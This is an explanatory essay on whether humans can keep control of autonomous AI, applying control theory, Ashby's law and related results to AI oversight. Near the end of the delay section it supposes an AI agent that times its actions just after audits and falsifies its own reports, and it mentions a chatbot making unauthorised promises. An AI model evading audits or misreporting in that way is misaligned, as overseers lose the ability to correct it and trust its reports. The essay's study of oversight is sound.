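# Can humans keep control of increasingly autonomous AI, and what must a control mechanism do to hold?

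## What it means to control an AI system, and why control is a hypothesis

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that turn information into predictions, text, decisions or actions. For a long time, people mostly asked these programs questions and chose what to do with the answers. AI agents instead carry out long chains of actions, such as writing and running software or answering a company's mail, without a person deciding each step. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions on its own. The people who build autonomous systems usually assume that somebody will notice an unwanted effect and correct it before it does much harm.

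In their announcement for the *Limits to Control Workshop*, Lummis, Ellen and Veron (2025) argued that as AI systems grow more autonomous, enough control over them "is no longer a given" and becomes a hypothesis. This raises the questions of how a control mechanism must operate, what limits its capacity to track and correct an AI system's effects, and whether it provides stability or gives way to runaway effects. Stability means that deviations shrink or stay bounded after a disturbance. Runaway effects feed their own growth faster than corrections reduce them. For example, a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker produces a small runaway effect, since each pass through the amplifier makes the next one louder.

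The organisers left room for a reassuring answer. Anders Sandberg's session on theoretical limits to control was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The question also came up outside Louisville. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from the month before, lists assessing loss-of-control risk among its topics.

### Two definitions of control

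In *Limits to Control*, Remmelt Ellen defines control as steering. System A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the states A desires. A state is a full description of B at some moment, and the desired states are a subset of all the states B could be in. Ellen adds that engineering this kind of control over an autonomous AI requires tracking its effects (detecting them, modeling them, and measuring how far they stray) and then correcting them. The definition suits proofs because mathematicians can ask whether any signal from A could bring B into the desired subset. It doesn't specify where the desired states come from or whether A can change which states it desires.

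*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control when they can choose realistic goals that would not come about by themselves, and can then reach them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls winning the lottery, which is possible to do honestly but not reliably, or tomorrow's sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does. The definition departs from engineering usage because a schoolteacher or a governing party can be in control without any lever to pull.

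The two definitions differ when people lose control of an outcome but no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues give the example of scientific publishing, where language models let people produce survey articles and other papers with almost no effort, while checking one still takes an expert an afternoon. The number of submissions overwhelmed the people who screen them. The preprint archive arXiv responded by refusing survey and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. No AI system took over the archive or resisted an instruction, but the screeners could no longer screen submissions as they had intended, and they recovered by narrowing what they accepted. Courts face a similar imbalance with fabricated evidence, which is much easier to generate than to expose.

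The steering definition can cover such cases if B stands for the stream of submissions. This is a sensible extension, and it suggests treating the AI and the part of the world it affects as the controlled system. Control over a system is then the ability to keep its effects within a chosen range. But the goal-based definition also has a weakness, because a controller that may reset its goals can stay "in control" by lowering them each year. A test for control must therefore fix the goal beforehand.

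Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people fail to constrain the AI itself. Chin and colleagues define it broadly enough to include missing a train. Evidence is easier to judge with a definition between these two, in which loss of control is a state where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system quickly enough to matter. This state comes in degrees, and people can often reverse it.

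### The control loop

A controller is any person, team, institution, program or mixture of these that controls a system. It works through a control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, compares that with a goal, decides what to do and makes corrections.

A thermostat has to keep an office within two degrees of 20 °C. It doesn't choose this range; a person sets it on the dial. A sensor reads the air temperature, and the device compares the reading with the range. If the room has dropped to 17.5 °C, a fixed rule switches the heating on and the radiators warm the room. The sensor then reads the temperature again, which shows whether the correction worked. The time between an effect occurring and a correction taking hold is called the loop delay. Here the delay is a few minutes, which is short enough because an office cools slowly.

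An AI agent that handles an online shop's email reads messages, looks up orders, writes replies and grants refunds. It runs a quick loop of its own, reading each customer's answer and adjusting. The loop that matters for the shop is the one around it, in which the shop checks and corrects the agent. Its evidence is logs, a sample of replies, refund totals and complaints, all of which are partial, and the complaints usually come late. Instead of a setting on a dial, the standard is a refund policy, consumer law and many unwritten expectations, such as how to address a customer whose husband has just died. An overseer, the person or program that judges the agent's behaviour and can order a correction, decides whether something has gone wrong. The correction might be new instructions, the loss of authority to grant refunds, an apology to the customers concerned, or switching the agent off, but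 none of these can unsend an email.

An AI system that serves many people can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone notices. Klarna, a payments company, reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, or roughly 3,200 an hour. Suppose such an assistant is wrong about something that comes up in one conversation in a hundred, and staff review its answers once a day. By the time they spot the error, more than 750 customers may have the wrong answer.

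### Four conditions

Designing a control loop is not enough to give someone control. Chin and colleagues name four things that whoever is in control must have: the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and subsystems whose goals align with the higher-level ones.

A firm may struggle to change its goals once it has built its operations around an AI system that it cannot easily redirect. The shop may decide that keeping customers matters more than saving on refunds. If its agent still pursues the old target and costs too much to replace, the shop can state the new goal but cannot act on it.

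The control loop can fail at any stage. Sensors can be too coarse or biased towards what is easy to count. An overseer with too many alarms may make no decision, and a correct decision can come after the damage is done. These faults hide one another. For example, a manager who sees only the cases an agent has closed will get a favourable view of its work.

Requisite variety, a condition from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, means that a controller has enough different responses to match the disturbances it must counter. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system could do from what it will do, because a powerful heater that its owner has capped to save fuel fails in the same blizzard. A company can also lose variety by hiring fewer people. Klarna's AI assistant resolved routine queries in under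 two minutes, against a reported average of eleven for staff, and the company cut back on hiring. This left it with fewer ways to respond to unusual cases, and service on those cases got worse. The chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far and began to rehire.

Misaligned sub-goals can defeat a controller even when every part works. A delivery firm that pays drivers for each barcode they scan may find that they scan the barcodes and keep the parcels. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow, as though its goal were to please the customer. No check by the airline stopped the promise from reaching the passenger.

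Chin and colleagues note that variety and alignment often conflict. If a company restricts its agent to five approved replies, the agent will make very few unauthorised promises, but it will also give very little help with problems those replies don't cover. Much of the commercial case for autonomy depends on this trade-off.

### Levels of autonomy, and who is in control

Autonomy increases in steps. At the lowest step, the email agent drafts replies and a clerk sends them. At the next, the agent sends routine replies itself, but refunds still need approval. Then it settles refunds too, and a manager reads a sample every Friday. With still more autonomy, it might start changing the shop's delivery terms to reduce complaints. It would then be setting sub-goals, and Chin and colleagues would count it as an entity in its own right as well as a tool. The highest step is Ellen's "fully autonomous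 AI", an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its surroundings and maintains itself without humans or any other organic life, which no shop has today. Each step removes a point at which a person could stop an action before it happens, so control depends more on correcting actions afterwards.

An organisation's formal approval process may not be the one people follow. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many Koreans read as mockery of the democracy movement. According to the accounts that Chin and colleagues collect, a generative AI tool had supplied the phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. People had the formal authority to reject the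 slogan, but nobody used it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes the same gap between formal and meaningful approval at much higher stakes. Scientists have called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval, but the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

Control also depends on whose goals are meant. If a driver steals his employer's truck, the driver controls the truck but the employer no longer does. The level of the goal matters too, because a smaller goal can fail without defeating a larger one. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments flooded, but five flooded and it sank. A shop can survive a hundred rude emails and still achieve its larger aims.

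At the largest scale, it is hard to say who the controller is. Lee (2022), in *Are We In Control*, asks whether "we" means all eight billion people, engineers, business leaders, or users, and what would happen today if someone had to switch off every computer on the planet. He doubts that any of these groups determines where technology goes, and cites the French philosopher Alain's image of the sea fashioning boats by sinking the bad ones. Chin and colleagues answer a related scepticism by setting a lower standard for control. They argue that someone who can reliably get results through constraints and incentives has imperfect control, like a shepherd who moves the flock without commanding each sheep. That seems right for firms and governments, but it establishes less for humanity as a whole, because no one is in the shepherd's position.

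### Why alignment does not settle the matter

Alignment here means shaping what a system tries to do, and some might argue that a system with the right goals needs no control. *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* distinguishes the two by how they relate to the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. Alignment changes the policy, while control works from outside through monitoring, limits on capability and an off switch.

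The problem of control begins with how an AI system gets its goals. In what Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the standard model, people define an objective and the machine pursues it, even if it is badly stated. Developers of language models mostly infer the objective instead. As a Gresham College (2026) lecture explains, people judge the system's outputs and a second model learns what they seem to prefer. The result is an estimate, which somebody has to check against the system's behaviour. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, thinks the hardest part is that this check cannot cover the most important cases, because a developer needs the system to refuse catastrophic options but cannot safely test it with a real one.

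Circumstances also change. Telling a driver to take the usual road serves the company until the road closes. In *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, Ellen goes much further, arguing that even a well-meaning machine would need feedback loops to detect and correct its effects, because no finite set of components can model the whole world it acts on. He and Forrest Landry think those loops must fail in the long run.

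One good objection is that the overseer no longer faces an opponent if the system wants to be corrected, a property researchers call corrigibility. Such a system would report its own mistakes, which shortens the loop delay, and would not resist being switched off. A commenter on Ellen's post went further, arguing that an aligned and highly capable AI would foresee the drift Ellen fears and choose a policy that avoids it, perhaps by designing a successor robust enough to stay aligned. Ellen replied that this assumes the robustness in dispute. A reader of the workshop announcement also raised the point about motivation, and the reply was that one should not feel safe when control depends on an agent's cooperation, unless there are very strong reasons to believe the agent is honest.

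A cooperative agent does make the control problem easier, because it removes deliberate concealment, which is probably the hardest problem for a sensor. But cooperation does not reveal effects that neither the agent nor the overseer has noticed, and the claim that the agent will behave cooperatively itself needs evidence. If the AI also takes over the correcting, the controller is a program, and people keep control only to the extent that they can still reset the program's goals.

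*Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong* argues that talk of constraining and monitoring advanced AI systems has crowded out the question of what it would mean for them to behave well. This is a fair criticism, because a controller can hold a system steadily to a bad goal.

### The hypothesis in testable form

"Humans can control AI" is too loose to be wrong. A testable version names a controller and a system, the effects that count, the tolerance and the period. For the shop it might run: *the support manager can keep the email agent's unauthorised promises below one in 10,000 messages, and make good each one within a day, for a year that includes the Christmas rush.*

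An auditor can check that by reading randomly chosen messages. If 30,000 of them contain no such promise, the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about one in 10,000. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which is doubtful for software, where one bad instruction can spoil thousands of replies at once. The auditor should also compare a period with the manager's corrections to one without them. If the two look alike, the agent was harmless without the corrections, so the manager was not controlling it.

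Ellen's version has the same parts. The system is any self-maintaining AI, the effects are its effects on the conditions humans need to survive, the tolerance is the range of those conditions in which humans can live, and the period is hundreds of years in practice and forever in theory. No audit will cover that period, so anyone who asserts or denies this form of the hypothesis has to argue from premises about machines and their surroundings, and then find evidence for those premises.

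## What control theory says about speed, delay and stability

The shop's support manager can keep her email agent within its limits only if her corrections arrive soon enough and are about the right strength. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer changing systems, quantifies both requirements. Engineers developed it for steam engines, amplifiers and aircraft, but its simplest results depend on little more than how fast a deviation grows and how late the correction comes.

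### Negative and positive feedback

A system has feedback when what it does affects what it does next. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, opposes a deviation. Positive feedback, as when a microphone picks up its own amplified sound, adds to it. Enough positive feedback makes a system unstable, so that a small deviation grows unless someone corrects it. *The Feedback Amplifier*, Åström's lecture on the history of the field, lists stabilising an unstable system and making good systems from bad components among the powers of feedback.

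Delay can turn negative feedback into positive feedback. Someone in a cold shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change because the warm water is still in the pipe, and turns it further. Then the water scalds, and they turn the tap too far back. Each turn suited the temperature at that moment, but by the time it took effect the temperature had crossed to the other side of the target, so the correction made the deviation worse. Small turns avoid this despite the delay, while large ones produce swings that grow.

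Steam engines had the same trouble: a badly adjusted governor made the engine surge and slow in turn. Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) defines a governor as a part of a machine that keeps its speed nearly uniform when the driving power or the load varies. In most governors, a spinning weight moved outwards as the engine sped up and worked a brake or a valve. More than 75,000 governors were running in England by 1868, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* lecture slides.

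Maxwell showed how to predict this from the machine's equations. After a small disturbance, the motion is a sum of terms of the form e^(st), where the possible values of s are the roots of an equation that describes the machine. A term grows if the real part of its root is positive and dies away if it is negative, and it oscillates if the root is complex. The governor is therefore stable if every root has a negative real part. Maxwell could find the full conditions for this only for equations up to the third degree, and he hoped mathematicians would solve the rest. Edward Routh found the general criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895.

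### A worked example

Suppose the shop has a second agent, which orders stock and learns about demand from its own past orders. If it orders too much this week, its forecast for next week rises, so the excess grows by itself. A shortage grows in the same way. Let x be the deviation from the right stock level and a the rate at which it grows. The manager corrects in proportion to the deviation, with strength k, but the stock figures she sees are τ days old. The rate at which x changes is then

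dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

If the figures were up to date, any k larger than a would work, and a stronger correction would work faster. With old figures, a manager who corrects too strongly keeps correcting after the excess has gone, because the figures still include it. The shelves empty, and some days later the manager sees the shortage and over-orders.

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, work through this equation. Maxwell's approach also leads to their result. Putting x = e^(st) into the equation gives s = a − k·e^(−sτ), and the system changes between stable and unstable where the real part of s passes through zero. This happens at s = 0, when k equals a and the correction only just matches the growth. It also happens when s is purely imaginary and x swings back and forth without growing or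 shrinking. Solving for the delay in that case gives

τ* = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

For any k above a, the system is stable when the delay is shorter than τ* and unstable when it is longer. A weaker correction allows a longer delay, and as k falls towards a, τ* rises towards 1/a without reaching it. If the delay is 1/a or more, no value of k makes the system stable. A quantity that grows at rate a doubles in about 0.69/a, so the loop delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

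Fueyo, Mazanti and colleagues (2022) state in *On the pole placement of scalar linear delay systems with two delays* that x eventually changes at the rate a − 1/τ when such a correction uses the best k. This rate is negative only if aτ is below 1. The table combines the two results.

| aτ | Loop delay in doubling times | Corrections that work | Time to halve a deviation, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
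| 0.1 | 0.14 | k from a to about 15a | one ninth of a doubling time |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | k from a to about 2.5a | one doubling time |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | k from a to about 1.17a | nine doubling times |
| 1 or more | 1.44 or more | none | never |

If the stock error doubles every ten days, a is about 7 per cent a day. With figures that are a day and a half old, the manager can cancel between 7 and 100 per cent of the reported excess each day and still bring it down. With week-old figures, the range is about 7 to 18 per cent a day. At thirteen days it is 6.9 to 8.1 per cent, and at fifteen days no rate of correction brings the excess down.

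With such a narrow window, even a small error in the manager's estimate matters. At thirteen days she might aim for the middle of the range, but if the true growth rate is a tenth higher than she thought, her correction is too weak and the excess keeps growing. If she responds by doubling the correction, she causes growing oscillations. Even with the ideal setting, a deviation takes ninety days to halve, and a shop will probably meet several new disturbances in that time. An overseer near the limit therefore has almost no protection in practice, even though the loop is stable in theory.

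### Making better use of late information

The limit of 1/a applies to a controller that reacts to one old reading. Fueyo and colleagues show that adding a second reading, twice as old, raises the limit to 1.5/a, because the controller can then respond to the trend as well as the level. For more elaborate controllers, Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018) report a limit of 2/a, or about 2.9 doubling times, in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*. Their limit is for a system with a single growing deviation and a linear controller with fixed settings that must cope with every delay from zero up to the maximum. They note that the maximum delay is still unknown for most systems with several growing deviations.

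If the delay is known exactly, a controller can compensate for it by predicting the system's future state. Kunisch and Rodrigues estimate the present state from sensor readings, add the effect of corrections that have been sent but haven't yet acted, and run a model of the system forward by the delay τ. The controller then acts on the predicted state as if there were no delay. In the shop, the manager would work out what the stock will be when her next order change takes effect.

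Prediction becomes less accurate as the delay grows, because an error in today's estimate grows along with the deviation. Over three doubling times a 1 per cent error becomes 8 per cent, and over ten it becomes more than ten times the original quantity. Prediction also needs a good model of the growth, which is hardest to obtain for a system that nobody has watched for long. Some systems tolerate almost no delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues mention wave-like systems in which an arbitrarily small delay can turn a stabilising correction into a destabilising one.

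### The data-rate theorem

A controller can be quick and still fail because it receives too little information. Suppose the manager knows only that the stock is within 100 crates of the right level, and that deviations double every ten days. Ten days later, the stock could be off by up to 200 crates either way. A one-word message, "over" or "under", halves that range. One such message every ten days stops her uncertainty from growing, but she needs more information to reduce it or to absorb any new disturbance.

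The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise a system. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) states it for a linear system that multiplies a deviation by λ at each step. A controller can stabilise the system if and only if it receives more than log₂ λ bits per step, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A deviation that doubles at each step requires more than 1 bit per step, and one that grows tenfold requires more than about 3.3. If several deviations grow independently, their requirements add up, and deviations that shrink on their own add nothing. *Feedback control under data rate constraints* (Zampieri, 2007), a survey, describes how the data rate also limits how closely and how quickly a controller can bring a system to its target.

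Unreliable reporting raises the requirement. Minero and colleagues consider a link whose capacity varies at random, and find that an average rate that would suffice on a steady link is not enough, because the deviation grows more during bad spells than the controller can correct during good ones. In the extreme case, where each report either arrives complete or is lost, their condition works out to losing fewer than one report in four if the deviation doubles each step, and fewer than one in a hundred if it grows tenfold, however detailed the reports are. They measure stability by the average squared deviation, which gives heavy weight to rare, large deviations.

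One bit per doubling is very little, and any manager with a daily spreadsheet receives far more, but the bits have to be about the deviation that is growing. The classical theorem assumes that the system is measured perfectly and that only the link to the controller loses information. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the case where the sensor limits the information instead. They count only the new information that each reading carries about the growing part of the system, given all the earlier readings, and prove that this must be at least log₂ of the growth factor per step. Later processing cannot make up for a shortfall in the readings.

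In some cases, Li and colleagues can calculate an upper limit on how much information a sensor provides. If that limit is below what control requires, no controller will work with that sensor. A sensor that meets the requirement may still need to exceed it by some margin, because uncertainty can be small by the usual information measure and still leave room for occasional large errors. For an AI agent, this means that the volume of its logs is a poor measure of oversight, because even a very large log contains no information about a growing fault that leaves no trace in it.

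### Gunter Stein's warning

Gunter Stein, who designed flight controls at Honeywell, gave a lecture called "Respect the Unstable" in 1989. In the printed version, Stein (2003) complained that control engineers had come to value abstract mathematics over its physical consequences, just as society was letting these engineers run more dangerous machines. He set out three facts about unstable systems: they are measurably harder to control than stable ones, their safety depends on the controller working, and no controller of limited strength can stabilize them from every starting state.

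Stein supported the first fact with a result that Hendrik Bode had found for amplifiers. The sensitivity of a control loop is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without, so feedback helps only where sensitivity is below one and makes matters worse where it is above one. Sensitivity depends on how fast the disturbance varies, and Bode's integral shows that a designer cannot lower it at every frequency at once. In a stable system, improvement at some frequencies brings an equal deterioration at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. In an unstable system, the total deterioration exceeds the improvement by an amount proportional to the growth rate of the instability. Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move it but not get rid of it.

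The designer must also keep the penalty, the added sensitivity to disturbances, within the loop's available bandwidth, which is the range of frequencies over which its parts respond as the designer expects. If the designer spreads the penalty evenly over that range, the smallest achievable sensitivity is e^(πp/Ω), where p is the growth rate of the instability and Ω is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth ten times the growth rate, the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of about 1.4. That factor rises to 4.8 when the bandwidth is only twice the growth rate, and to 23 when the two are equal. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft was a bandwidth at least ten times the growth rate.

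A short stick is harder to balance on a hand than a broomstick because it falls faster, and a person's eyes, nerves and arm can follow movements only up to about two cycles a second. Stein calculated that sensitivity rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives a matching limit on delay. A standard controller that reacts to the stick's angle and speed can tolerate a delay of up to √(2l/g), where l is the stick's length and g is the acceleration of gravity. This is 0.45 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.14 seconds for a ten-centimetre stick.

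Stein's second fact matters because equipment breaks. Even very good electronics failed about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so designers of unstable aircraft install several copies of the controller and follow the majority output. Three copies can tolerate one failure, and five can tolerate two. Extra copies don't protect against a design error that they all share. The Airbus A320 therefore carried computers with different processors, and separate teams wrote their software in different languages. An AI system that oversees copies of itself would have the same weakness, since it may make the same mistakes as the copies.

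The third fact is that every correction has limited strength, so past some size, a deviation grows faster than the strongest available correction can reduce it. The Saab JAS-39 Gripen, an unstable fighter, crashed on landing in February 1989, even though its control hardware seems to have worked. The control surfaces could move only so fast, and when the controller commanded faster movement, the corrections fell behind and the aircraft began to oscillate. Saab redesigned the control program, lost another aircraft to a similar cause in 1993, and redesigned it again, this time successfully.

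### Fast aircraft and slow reactors

An unstable system can be operated safely. The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was so unstable at low speeds that a deviation doubled in roughly 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its designers accepted this instability in exchange for efficiency at supersonic speeds, and they relied on three digital computers with three simpler analogue backups. The bandwidth available for control was less than seven times the rate at which deviations grew, so the aircraft could not meet the usual military safety margins and flew under a special exemption. It completed 374 test flights without an accident.

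The instability in the Chernobyl reactor grew more slowly. At low power, more steam in the reactor's tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. Stein estimated from the final power rise that the power doubled in about 0.35 to 0.46 seconds, which made the reactor as easy to balance as a ten-foot broomstick. On the night of 25 April 1986, the operators prepared an electrical test. They let the power fall below the permitted minimum, withdrew most of the control rods to bring it back up, and switched off automatic shutdown circuits that would have interrupted the test. When the steam began to build, the automatic controller drove in the available rods at full speed, but they were too few and too slow to stop the power rise.

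The X-29 survived a much faster instability because its controller was faster still and had enough force. Stein counted the operators and their rules as part of the Chernobyl controller, and blamed its designers for relying on written rules that hardware could have enforced. If the operators had been unable to disable the circuits, he argued, there would have been time for an automatic shutdown even late in the sequence. His account is a control engineer's simplified reading, but it gives a useful example of a human institution removing its own means of correction.

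Nuclear reactors can normally be controlled because some of their neutrons are delayed. When a uranium nucleus splits, almost all the new neutrons appear at once. If a reactor ran on these prompt neutrons alone, and each generation were 0.1% larger than the last, its power could nearly triple in a second or less. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred appears later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay over seconds to about a minute. Operators keep the reactor below the point where prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. The chain reaction then depends on the delayed neutrons, and with the same 0.1% excess, power takes something like a minute to nearly triple. This gives motors time to move the control rods, but the delay no longer helps once prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves.

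If an overseer is too slow, these cases suggest either speeding up the controller or slowing down the controlled system. In the worked example, halving the loop delay does as much good as halving the growth rate, because whether any correction works depends only on their product, aτ.

Making a controller faster usually means replacing people with a program. The X-29's pilot still chose where to fly, but he could not keep the aircraft in the air without the computers. A company that uses one AI system to monitor another in real time is in a similar position, and has to establish that the monitor works. A company can instead slow a system by capping how many messages an agent may send in an hour or by releasing it to a few customers at a time. This keeps people in the control loop but gives up some of the speed that made the agent worth buying. The Chernobyl accident suggests that such a cap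 should be hard to switch off.

### How far the results carry over to institutions and AI

The delay condition applies to effects that multiply, such as a forecast that learns from its own errors or software that copies itself. Many harmful effects of AI do not grow this way. If an assistant like Klarna's repeats an error until staff spot it, halving the delay halves the harm, and no length of delay makes correction impossible.

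It also applies to continuing, proportional correction. An overseer who can switch the whole system off does not need to find the right k, since switching it off removes the source of growth. The remaining concern is how much harm occurs before the shutdown. With a delay of five doubling times, the effect is 32 times as large when the switch works as it was when the trouble began. Whether that is acceptable depends on the starting size and on whether the effect stops with the system. For example, switching off the ordering agent stops the bad forecasts but leaves the warehouse full.

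In institutions, much of the loop delay can come after detection. A firm that detects a fault in an hour but needs a week to agree on a response has a delay of more than a week. The incidents of 2026 give some measured detection times for AI agents, but these are only lower bounds on the delay.

The equations also assume a known and steady growth rate. An engineer can use a wind tunnel to measure how an aircraft diverges, but the overseer of a new AI system may have to estimate growth from a handful of episodes. If growth accelerates, as it does in some models of AI development, a loop that is stable today can fail later even if the overseer is just as quick. Growth can also slow as a fault runs out of customers to affect or a computer virus runs out of machines to infect. So when the delay condition is broken, corrections of this kind will not contain the effect, but something else may still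 do so.

Another assumption is that the controller can measure the quantity that matters. Stock levels and pitch angles are easy to measure, but a customer's trust or an agent's honesty has to be inferred, so a control loop can be stable while regulating the wrong quantity. Similarly, *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) describes a simulated walker that can remain predictable after a fault while following the wrong path. The paper accordingly uses the data-rate theorem to motivate linking information to robustness, and does not claim that its simulation establishes the theorem's threshold. That caution seems right for AI agents in general, since nobody has written down equations of motion for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

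These gaps weaken the favourable results more than the unfavourable ones. A guarantee of stability requires the real system to match the model closely. But if an overseer's corrections arrive too late to control even a simple, fully known system, there is little reason to expect them to control a complicated one, unless the complications slow the growth.

The theorems also don't account for an opponent. Gusts of wind and stock errors aren't timed to evade correction, but an AI agent that knew the audit schedule and was trying to avoid correction could act just after each inspection, when the loop delay is longest. If it also wrote the reports, it could falsify them. The data-rate theorem concerns bits that carry information about the true state of the system, so a controller that receives a plausible false figure every minute may be worse off than one that receives an accurate figure once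 a day.

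## How much a controller must know and be able to do

A manager who gets prompt and accurate reports can still fail if none of her available responses fits the problem. The need for a sufficient range of responses is the condition of requisite variety, which Ashby quantified in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can take. His law limits how far a controller can narrow the range of outcomes with the responses it has. Whether the law shows that people cannot control machines cleverer than themselves, as writers on AI often argue, depends on conditions that short versions of it leave out.

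### Ashby's law

Suppose the shop's ordering agent can leave it with one to twelve surplus crates. The supplier takes back goods only in pallets of four crates, and at most two pallets at a time, so the manager can return nothing, four crates or eight. If she chooses well, she is always left with one to four surplus crates.

No other choice would leave fewer than four possible outcomes. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least one response must be used for at least four disturbances. Returning the same number of crates from different surpluses leaves different remainders, so those disturbances lead to at least four outcomes. By the same reasoning, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 12, or about 3.6, and the responses have log₂ 3, or about 1.6. The manager cannot remove the remaining 2 bits of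 variation.

The proof assumes that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If the supplier agreed to take back any surplus, a single response would deal with all twelve cases. An off switch works this way, because it stops many different faults without anyone having to know which one occurred. A barrier does too, and Ashby's example was the tortoise's shell, which reduces both bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the animal inside.

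The law also assumes that the manager knows the surplus before she responds. If she can't tell large surpluses from small ones in her reports, some of her responses are wasted. The variation she can remove is limited by how much information her responses carry about the disturbance, so choosing responses at random achieves nothing, however many she has.

The variety she needs depends on her goal. If the shop has room for four spare crates, three responses give her complete control. If it must end up with exactly the right stock, she needs twelve. Averages can hide this requirement. Suppose one surplus occurs nine times in ten and the other eleven share the remaining tenth equally. The disturbances have only about 0.8 bits of variety on average, less than her responses have, so she already satisfies the law as stated in bits. But twelve surpluses are still possible, and the rare ones may be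 the ones that matter.

### Reducing variety and adding to it

No manager has as much variety as the firm she runs. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to organisations, proposed two remedies. Attenuation reduces the variety that reaches the manager, and amplification increases her own. She can amplify her variety by hiring staff, training them and giving them better tools.

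Attenuation can mean limiting what happens or limiting what the manager sees. A £50 cap on the email agent's refunds prevents larger refunds. A weekly summary only reduces the detail the manager sees, and an unusual refund can go unnoticed in the total. Beer warned that managers who don't choose what to leave out will leave things out anyway, through ignorance.

In Chile, between 1971 and 1973, Beer helped design a system called Cybersyn for the country's nationalised industries. Factories sent in figures by telex, and a program checked them for unusual changes. It alerted the factory first, and alerted the next level of management only if the problem persisted. This left routine corrections to the people who knew most about them.

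Adomaitis, of the Swedish research institute RISE, similarly argues that controlling AI requires signals good enough to act on rather than access to every detail. He describes an experiment in which several AI agents worked for two weeks on a large software product with minimal human involvement. When every intermediate result had to pass a perfect check before the next step, the agents became slow and fell into repetitive loops. They made progress only after the experimenters allowed imperfections. Checking everything can therefore defeat the purpose of the system, but someone still has to decide which imperfections are safe to allow.

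### Whether a good controller needs a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. If it proved what the title suggests, nobody could control an AI system without something like a working model of it.

The theorem is about a regulator that observes the state of a system and chooses responses so that the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state. Varying the response would either make the outcome vary more or, if the outcome stayed the same, make the regulator needlessly complex. The regulator's responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby called this function a model.

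By that standard, the manager's rule for returning pallets is a model of her stock. So is a rule that gives the same response in every state, provided no other rule does better. Critics have objected that this standard is far weaker than what people usually mean by a model, which lets its owner predict what will happen or work out what would happen if something changed. The measure of success is also odd, because a manager who emptied the warehouse every night would have perfectly steady stock and count as an excellent regulator.

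John Wentworth proposed a corrected version of the theorem in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His controller receives information, stores some of it, and only later learns which of many goals it must serve. If those goals are varied enough, it has to store everything the information revealed about how likely each state of the system is. A manager who will only have to return pallets can remember "low", "medium" or "high", but one who may also have to arrange storage and insurance needs the actual number. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). An agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a wide range of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of cause and effect in those surroundings.

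With these repairs, how much a controller must know depends on how broad its task is. An overseer who enforces one fixed limit on an AI agent may need to know very little about it, but one who must keep the agent useful and harmless in circumstances nobody has listed needs a much better model of it.

Developers also need a model of the world when they test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no real consequences. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how simple that model can be. The model only has to reproduce the agent's interface, meaning the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Testing a small robot therefore doesn't require simulating the quantum physics of the whole planet. If the model reproduces the interface exactly, the agent cannot distinguish it from a full simulation, however intelligent the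 agent is.

A simulation that stores everything that has happened so far always works, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. With ten possible actions and ten possible outcomes at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ histories after twenty steps. Designers can merge histories that lead to the same future possibilities. Rosas and colleagues show that some models can be compressed further by using "quasi-probabilities", which need not behave like ordinary probabilities, but the result is harder to interpret. Tracing a bad outcome back to its causes requires another kind of model, and they conclude that no single model is best for every purpose.

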